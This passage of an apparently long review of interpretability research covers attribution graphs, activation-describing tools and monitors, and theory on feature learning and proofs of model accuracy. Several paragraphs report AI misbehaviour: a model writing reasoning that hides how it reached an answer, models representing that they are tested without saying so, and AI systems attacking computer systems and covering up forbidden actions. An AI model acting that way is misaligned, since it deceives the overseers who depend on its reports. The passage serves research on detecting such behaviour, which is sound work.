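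The graph contained a path from "Dallas" latents to "Texas" latents, which, together with latents for "capital", promoted "Austin". It also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". The team labelled and grouped the latents before intervening on the original model:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
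| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The "California" latents came from a similar prompt about Oakland. This swap is the best evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the answer "Sacramento". The team suppressed latents by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values. This could damage the model, but general damage is unlikely to produce the correct capital of another state.

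During an intervention, the team holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Direct effects before that layer therefore agree with the graph automatically, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem, so the team gives most weight to changes in the model's actual output. Swapping in latents for places other than US states also worked, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

Because of the direct connections, "the model reasoned from Dallas to Texas to Austin" is only part of the explanation. There is good evidence that the model represents Texas and uses it on this prompt, but the interventions don't establish how much of the preference for "Austin" comes from the two-step path and how much from the direct connections.

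### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a subjective estimate, and the published cases are successes that still cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The failures had several causes:

- **Attention.** Asked when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced "B" to a latent that was active near the correct option, but not to whatever made that option correct. Attention did the important work, and the graph takes attention patterns as given.
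- **Error nodes.** The model refused a garbled request for a program that steals passwords. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.
- **Silent latents.** By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku has active latents for being unable to answer, and a familiar name suppresses them. When the model answers a question, part of the explanation is that these latents are silent, but a graph of active latents leaves them out.
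- **Latents that are too narrow.** Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. The team had to group related latents by hand.

Labels can be wrong even when a graph is complete. Ameisen and colleagues studied two-digit addition, where they could plot each latent's activity on all 10,000 problems. The plots revealed many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text examples. One latent labelled "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Latents for something as vague as refusal must be much harder to label correctly.

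An attribution graph can reveal reasoning that doesn't appear in the model's written explanation. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out a calculation that appeared to lead to its answer, but the graph indicated that it had started from a target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate value.

### Later methods

In May 2025, Anthropic released an open-source library by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski for tracing circuits in models with public weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath later presented replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

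Tigges and colleagues drop the replacement model and trace circuits through the original model's neurons, which avoids reconstruction errors. Their results are hard to reconcile with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders substantially outperformed neurons on every metric they used. The comparisons used different models and different ways of describing neurons, and the tools for writing descriptions improved a great deal between early 2025 and late 2026.

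Two newer kinds of tool describe what an activation contains without tracing where it came from. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens turns activations into tokens, and it found the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original J-lens. Natural language autoencoders turn activations into full descriptions instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They confirmed these findings with independent methods, which is essential because such descriptions are often wrong.

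An analyst can use these tools to find a possible missing step much faster than with a graph, which takes a trained person one to two hours to understand. But the tools don't split the output into contributions, so they can't measure how much remains unexplained. The analyst also needs separate interventions to test whether the model used what the tools found.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

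In 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent advances might make it possible to understand how AI systems work internally before they become overwhelmingly powerful. The company's interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks fully by splitting them into components and describing how these interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

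A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Explaining single outputs has also become more urgent. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators of such incidents need to find out what drove the model's decisions.

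An investigator often does not need a complete explanation of an output. To find out whether a model broke a rule because it represented its situation as a test, it may be enough to show that this representation was present and that changing it changes the behaviour. But if the behaviour had two causes, each sufficient on its own, removing either one would leave it unchanged, and the investigator might wrongly dismiss both.

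Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already similarly moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. It now chooses problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress by experiment.

The clearest opposing view came before Anthropic's announcement. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the outlook for explaining networks is much better than he had feared. He thinks researchers can examine neurons directly, without first training a second model to untangle the network, and he proposes using large numbers of AI agents to test the resulting explanations. Explaining a single output this way requires either finding a set of neurons small enough for a person to follow or trusting AI agents to read a larger one.

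## Relating features to approximation, optimisation and generalisation

Explaining a single output does not tell us how often a network will be right. The approximation, optimisation and generalisation terms of the classical error bound are relevant to this, but they depend only on the network's outputs. Theorists have since brought features into each term, usually for artificial data whose relevant features they chose.

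### Adaptive and fixed features

A network with one hidden layer computes a weighted sum of n functions, one for each neuron. Lazy training mainly chooses the coefficients of this sum, while feature learning also changes the functions. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, worked out how much changing the functions can reduce approximation error.

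He treated the target as a sum of waves on the unit cube in d dimensions. A constant C measures how complicated the target is, by adding up each wave's size times its frequency. For the class of targets up to a given C, he proved two bounds on the average squared error:

- **Adaptive neurons.** For every target in the class, some choice of n neurons has an error of at most 4C²/n.
- **Fixed functions.** Whichever n functions one picks in advance, some target in the class has an error of at least a constant times n^(−2/d).

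Ignoring constants, when n = 10,000 and d = 100, 1/n is 0.0001 while n^(−2/d) is about 0.83. Halving n^(−2/d) would require 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as many fixed functions.

In the proof for adaptive neurons, Barron writes the target as an average over an infinite population of neurons, then draws n of them at random. The error of the sample's average shrinks like 1/n in any dimension. But the population depends on the target, so one can't draw the neurons before knowing the target.

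Any n fixed functions cannot closely approximate every wave in a set of 2n mutually perpendicular waves of length 1. The functions span at most n dimensions, so the squared lengths of the waves' projections onto that space add up to at most n. On average, at least half of each wave's squared length therefore lies outside the space, so at least one wave has a squared error of at least 1/2. In high dimensions, many such waves exist even at low frequencies. With 100 inputs, for example, 5,151 waves have frequencies that add up to 2 or less.

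The comparison of 0.0001 with 0.83 leaves out constants that matter. Barron's lower bound for fixed functions includes the factors C²/d² and about 0.00002. At n = 10,000 and d = 100, it is roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹ C², far below his upper bound of 4 × 10⁻⁴ C² for adaptive neurons. With d = 100, the two bounds prove an advantage for adaptive neurons only above about 3 billion neurons. Fixed functions may well do worse at much smaller n, but the theorem doesn't show it. C can also grow exponentially with d, although Barron lists many functions for which it grows only like d or its square root.

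The theorem proves that good neurons exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds them in a reasonable time for this class of targets. One also can't simply combine his rate with a convergence proof for lazy training, because the rate requires neurons that adapt and the proof keeps them fixed. Jiao and colleagues point out more generally that an approximation theorem and a training guarantee must be compatible before one can combine them.

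Barron, in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, also took account of the limited number of examples. With N examples, the bound on the total error is of the order of

C²/n + (nd/N) log N.

More neurons reduce the first term and increase the second. With C = 1, d = 100 and a million examples, the error is lowest at about 27 neurons, where it is about 0.07 (again ignoring constants). This assumes that training finds the best network of each size. Modern networks have far more neurons than this formula gives, so it is not a good guide to their size.

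The approximation error depends on the best features the architecture allows. One can test the features of a particular trained network by freezing its hidden layer and fitting a new readout. Given enough data to fit the readout well, the error on new data is in effect the approximation error of the learned features.

### Better features at the same loss

Optimisation error can't fall while the training loss is flat, but the features can still improve. Take a model a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) with target x₁, where the inputs are independent and have variance 1:

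| | a | w₁, w₂ | Loss | Loss after refitting a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0, 0.1 | 1.0001 | 1 |
| Later | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.010 |

The hidden unit has turned almost completely from x₂ towards x₁, but the loss has hardly changed because the output is still so small. Only *a* still needs to grow for the loss to fall.

Kumar (2026) proves in *Awakening of the Buddha* that this happens in nonlinear networks. The target depends on r perpendicular directions in the input, through functions such as t³ − 3t, and has an average square of 1. Gradient descent trains all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network at once, starting from very small random values. To track the features, Kumar compares the r leading eigenvectors of the average gradient outer product (AGOP) with the true directions. The alignment score is the squared cosine for the worst-recovered direction, so it is high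 only if the network has learned all r directions.

With high probability, the score has risen by at least 1/2 at some point while the loss is still close to 1. Refitting the readout at that point gives an error more than 0.399 lower than refitting it at the start, with the same limits on the coefficients. The network's own loss later falls below every value it had on the plateau.

That last guarantee is very weak. For a single direction and the cubic target, Kumar's formula guarantees a later improvement of only about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs and exact gradients, as if data were unlimited, and it may require an exponentially small starting scale. We therefore can't use it to work out how many examples or steps a practical network needs.

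The experiments are more encouraging. One target was the product of x₂ and SiLU(x₁), which the theorem for ReLU networks does not cover. Averaged over 50 random starts, the alignment score rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 updates and the error after refitting fell from 0.829 to 0.455, while the loss stayed near 1.

The individual neurons did not align with x₁ and x₂, though, and for targets that involve interactions they shouldn't. If each neuron depends on only x₁ or only x₂, their sum has the form g(x₁) + h(x₂), which cannot equal x₁x₂. Writing x₁x₂ as ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4 shows how neurons along mixed directions can represent it. An analyst who looked for one neuron per input would conclude that the network had not learned the features, even though it had already learned the right plane.

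### Measuring how well features suit a target

Refitting gives one number for the features as a whole. Li and Lin (2025), in *Supporting Evidence for the Adaptive Feature Program Across Diverse Models*, split that number into parts. Their programme treats a network as a trainable feature map with a linear readout on top, and gradient descent trains both together. The features are perpendicular functions eⱼ of length 1, each with a weight λⱼ that determines how quickly the readout can learn to use it. Let fⱼ be the target's coefficient on eⱼ. The feature error measure adds up three things:

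- the part of the target that no combination of the features can represent;
- a cost ε² for every feature whose weight is at least a threshold δ, because the readout has to estimate its coefficient from noisy data;
- the sum of fⱼ² over the features below the threshold, which the readout ignores.

With N examples, ε² is about 1/N. The threshold corresponds to stopping training early, since features with small weights take longest to learn.

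Suppose there are 100 features, the target is 2e₁₀₀, and ε² = 0.01. If e₁₀₀ has the lowest weight, the readout has to include all 100 features to use it, which gives an error of 100 × 0.01 = 1. Leaving it out would give an error of 4. If training raises e₁₀₀ to the highest weight, a threshold just below that weight keeps only e₁₀₀, and the error falls to 0.01. The network could represent the same functions before and after training, so its approximation error is unchanged, but it now needs far less data because the useful feature comes first.

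Li and Lin show that the measure falls during training in several simplified models, steadily in some and in distinct phases in others. Their main analysis replaces the training examples with a noisy measurement of each target coefficient, which is easier to study. The measure is useful for proving theorems about feature learning, but computing it requires the target's true coefficients. Nobody can compute it for a language model, because the target has no known formula.

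### How many examples a network needs

Learned features have their clearest theoretical advantage in generalisation. A single-index target, such as (x₁ + x₂)³, has the form g(u·x), so it depends on the input x only through one direction u. A multi-index target, such as x₁x₂ + x₃², depends on several directions and has the form g(Ux), where the rows of U are the directions. Knowing the directions makes either kind of target much easier to learn, because the learner then only has to fit g, which has few inputs.

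A kernel method with fixed features needs about d^p examples to learn polynomials of degree p in d dimensions, even if each polynomial depends on just one direction. In 100 dimensions there are over 4 million different products of exactly four inputs (allowing repeats), and the kernel isn't weighted towards the few that matter.

*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer network can learn such targets from about d examples, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. An earlier result for networks required about d² examples. Any method needs at least on the order of d examples, so the new result is close to optimal.

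Early in training, gradient descent repeatedly multiplies each neuron's weight vector by nearly the same matrix, much as in Neural LoFi. Directions that matter for the target have large eigenvalues, and directions that only reflect noise in the sample have smaller ones. Suppose two relevant directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, and a noise direction has 0.4. If all three start equal, their sizes change like this:

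| Steps | Eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalue 0.8 | Noise, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.00001 | 10⁻²⁰ |

After one step, the neuron still contains a lot of noise. After 50 steps, it has lost the noise but also the weaker relevant direction. In the proof, first-layer training stops at an intermediate time and readout training begins, because training the features for longer would make the network worse.

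The main assumption is that the matrix responds to every relevant direction. With squared error, this assumption fails for the target x₁x₂x₃, as it does for Neural LoFi. Squaring the labels would fix this, because x₁²x₂²x₃² tends to be large when x₁² is. A different loss function can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a suitable transformation of the labels exists for most common targets. Their result does not cover targets with a certain staircase structure, in which the network can find some directions only after it has learned others.

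Two-layer networks mostly learn features that are linear in the input. In *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023) studied targets of the form g(xᵀAx), where the relevant feature is quadratic. They kept the first layer random, trained the second for a single gradient step, and then trained the readout. After that step, the second layer approximately computes a smoothed version of the target. For these targets, smoothing removes most of g and leaves roughly a multiple of xᵀAx, so the readout only has to learn a function of one variable.

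Their bound on the risk has separate terms for how well a function of the learned feature can match the target, how many examples it takes to learn the feature, and how complicated the remaining function is. Unlike the classical bound, it explicitly includes something inside the network. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to several quadratic features at once. It also shows that a network can reuse these features to learn a new g, and that the number of extra examples needed doesn't depend on d.

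The table compares these results for d = 100 and p = 4, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors:

| Target | Fixed kernel | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Single-index polynomial of degree p, three-layer network (Nichani and colleagues) | d^p = 100 million | d² = 10,000 |
| Multi-index polynomial of degree p, two-layer network (Zhang and colleagues) | d^p = 100 million | d = 100 |
| Polynomial of degree p in a few quadratic features, three-layer network (Fu and colleagues) | d^(2p) = 10¹⁶ | d⁴ = 100 million |

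These numbers show how the requirements grow with d, not that 100 examples would be enough in practice. The theorem of Fu and colleagues also needs a hidden layer of about d⁶ units, which is 10¹² for d = 100. One of its error terms shrinks only as d^(−1/6), so even with a single feature, and again ignoring constants, d must be a million for that term to fall to 0.1.

### Learned features that do worse

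All the networks in that table benefit from learning features. Bhandarkar and Hanin worked out when feature learning doesn't help deep linear networks after one gradient step. The new features only multiply the ridge regression predictor by a constant c of at least 1, which can undo some of the shrinkage from the ridge penalty but also amplifies noise.

For example, suppose the correct coefficient is 1 and ridge regression gives 0.6 on average, with a variance v caused by noise in the training data. The expected squared error after multiplying by c is

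(1 − 0.6c)² + c²v.

Raising c from 1 to 1.2 lowers the error from 0.21 to 0.15 when v = 0.05, but increases it from 0.46 to 0.51 when v = 0.3.

In their model, the inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, called the spike, where the variance is 1 + γ. The phase diagram has γ on one axis and a signal-to-noise ratio on the other. This ratio compares how strongly the target depends on the spike with the noise in the labels. Each point compares the lowest error that each set of features can reach with its own best ridge penalty, so a badly chosen penalty can't explain a higher error from the initial features.

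The learned features perform better when the spike and the signal are both strong enough, and worse elsewhere in the diagram. Bhandarkar and Hanin also derive a range of signal-to-noise ratios in which learned features are guaranteed to perform better. With one example for every five dimensions and γ = 10, their formula gives a range from 0.13 to 0.48. With γ = 0.25, the range only starts at 5.5. Learned features may still perform better outside the range, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

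The study covers one step in a linear network, so it leaves open how often fully trained networks end up with harmful features. But it shows that a change towards the target, which many measures of feature learning would count as progress, can worsen predictions on new data.

### From a mechanism to a proved accuracy

The results above predict performance from assumptions about the data and the training. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, started from a trained network instead. They worked out how it computes its answers and used this to prove how accurate it is. Such a proof covers one network, so it doesn't require bounding the generalisation error uniformly over a whole class of networks.

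Gross and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Across 151 random starts, its average accuracy was 0.9992. The network copies the numbers it attends to, and it attends much more to larger ones. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input contains 40, 39 and two much smaller numbers, about 77% of the attention goes to 40.

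Anyone can prove the exact accuracy by running all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. This takes no understanding of the network but becomes impossible for longer inputs. Knowing the mechanism shortens the proof:

| Method | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Also treat parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 0.702 |

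The second method works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network answers correctly when the remaining places all hold the same distractor, whichever number from the input it is, then it also answers correctly when they hold a mixture of those distractors. The proof therefore takes about 4 million times less computation than running every input, and this weakens the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points.

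The third method needs even less computation, but it uses the worst case for each part separately. Suppose two parts contribute y and −y to the margin of the right answer, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. Their sum is always 0, but their separate minimums are 0 and −10, so a proof that treats them separately can only guarantee −10. Moving the shared variation from one part to the other before taking the minimum avoids much of this loss. Without this step, the proved accuracy would have been only 0.349.

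An explanation can be graded by the length of the proof and the tightness of its bound together. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method as a test of accuracy and simplicity, and notes that the two are in tension. In the transformer, the proof approximates the attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Proofs of the same type gave tighter bounds for the networks where this approximation was more accurate.

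The proofs are not very competitive as a way of measuring accuracy. By a standard statistical bound, testing 10,000 random inputs would show with 99% confidence that the true accuracy is at most 1.5 percentage points below the measured one. However, the proofs give certainty, and they also provide evidence about the explanation itself.

The main obstacle to proving useful bounds for larger networks is unexplained noise. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but without information about their signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Over several matrices or layers, this worst case can grow until the bound is useless. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

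### Later proofs and estimates

Later work extended the analysis to nonlinear layers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the MLP of a small transformer approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve. This let them usefully bound the MLP's error in time proportional to its parameter count, without running the network on every input.

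Proofs can also help settle disagreements between explanations. Two earlier teams had explained differently how networks learn to combine the elements of a group, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, could not get a useful accuracy bound from either explanation. Using their own explanation, which combines parts of both, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. This was three times faster than running every input. The low bounds for the other networks could mean that those networks work differently or just that the proof is too loose.

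Researchers have since tried to scale up by proving narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a mechanism found on one input to a pretrained transformer and certifies that it also holds for small perturbations of that input.

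Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit with three connections in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The circuit decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quote mark. A solver confirmed that, on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, the circuit chooses correctly and small changes to its final activation do not alter the choice. But Somani had to rebuild the model to make this possible, for instance by removing its normalisation layers and replacing attention heads with short programs, so the proof applies to the rebuilt model rather than the original. Such simplicity is also fragile, since an exact circuit for a nearly identical task with brackets needed all 144 attention heads.

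Another option is to give up worst-case guarantees. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs, by tracking the approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer. On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling. It did especially well on rare events, which random testing easily misses. However, these networks are untrained, so they contain no learned features, and the theorems guarantee a small error only on average over random weights. If the method can be extended to trained networks, it could avoid the problem of compounding noise, because it assumes that unexplained variation is typical rather than worst-case.

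### Which of two predictive features a network learns

These results can be read as bringing features into the classical theory. Barron's theorem explains why adaptive features can reduce approximation error, Kumar's result shows progress that the training loss does not reflect, and Nichani and colleagues include a term for feature learning in a bound on the risk. A more sceptical reader would object that the theorems apply only where someone has already decided which features are relevant, and that they leave open which of two equally predictive features a network will learn.

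The objection about knowing the features in advance is partly unfair. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, gradient descent has to find the directions that matter, and Gross and colleagues discovered their mechanism by examining the trained network. But the theorist still has to know that the target depends on a few directions. Kumar's alignment score and Li and Lin's measure both require the true answer, which no one can supply for photographs or text.

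The objection about competing features is more serious, because the usual assumptions rule the problem out. In the earlier example, an animal's shape and its background always agreed in the training data, so a model could use either. This can't happen with independent Gaussian inputs, because two continuous functions that agree on such inputs with probability 1 are the same function. A theorem for Gaussian data can therefore show that a network finds the relevant direction, but not which direction it would learn if two predicted equally well.

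The training equations can sometimes determine which features a model relies on even when the risk can't. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let x₁ = 2y and x₂ = y. Both inputs predict the label perfectly. For a linear model whose weights start at zero, every gradient step is a multiple of (2, 1), so training with squared error ends at the weights 0.4 and 0.2. The input x₁ then contributes 0.8 of the output and x₂ only 0.2. The model therefore still gives the right answer if x₂ later changes sign, but not if x₁ does. Multiplying x₂ by 10 before training would reverse this without adding any information. The power-iteration argument suggests that in nonlinear networks, too, features with a stronger signal crowd out the rest if training goes on too long.

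Real classifiers also make such choices, sometimes badly, as the one that predicted professions from gender did. Modular addition allows a more controlled experiment. Zhong and colleagues, as described by Yip and colleagues, found that small transformers learn one of two algorithms, the "clock" or the "pizza", depending on how much their attention can vary. The clock, which Nanda and colleagues found, multiplies the cosines and sines of the two numbers a and b. The pizza averages them first, which scales the score of every answer by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, where the frequency k is the angle added when a number increases by 1. When k(a − b) is close to π, this factor is almost zero, so the frequency is nearly useless for that pair.

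The pizza networks compensate with a second frequency twice as high, for which the factor is then close to 1, so their scores look more like the clock's than one would expect. Both kinds of network are trained on the same task, so the difference comes from the architecture. An accuracy test can't distinguish the two algorithms if both always give the right answer.

Somani's smaller models show that installing a mechanism doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. He replaced attention heads with programs that did the task and then retrained the rest of the model. Performance recovered, but the model had learned to bypass the programs. When he changed the training so that removing a program would hurt performance, a later attention head did the work instead. Only a training objective that suppressed these alternatives made the programs necessary.

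A proof based on a model's mechanism can go further than an ordinary risk bound when the input distribution changes. Gross and colleagues note that their method also works for other input distributions. An analyst who knows how a model combines two features can therefore calculate a new bound for data in which those features disagree, without retraining the model. The analyst still needs a precise description of the new data, which is easy to give for lists of four numbers but very hard to give for photographs of animals.
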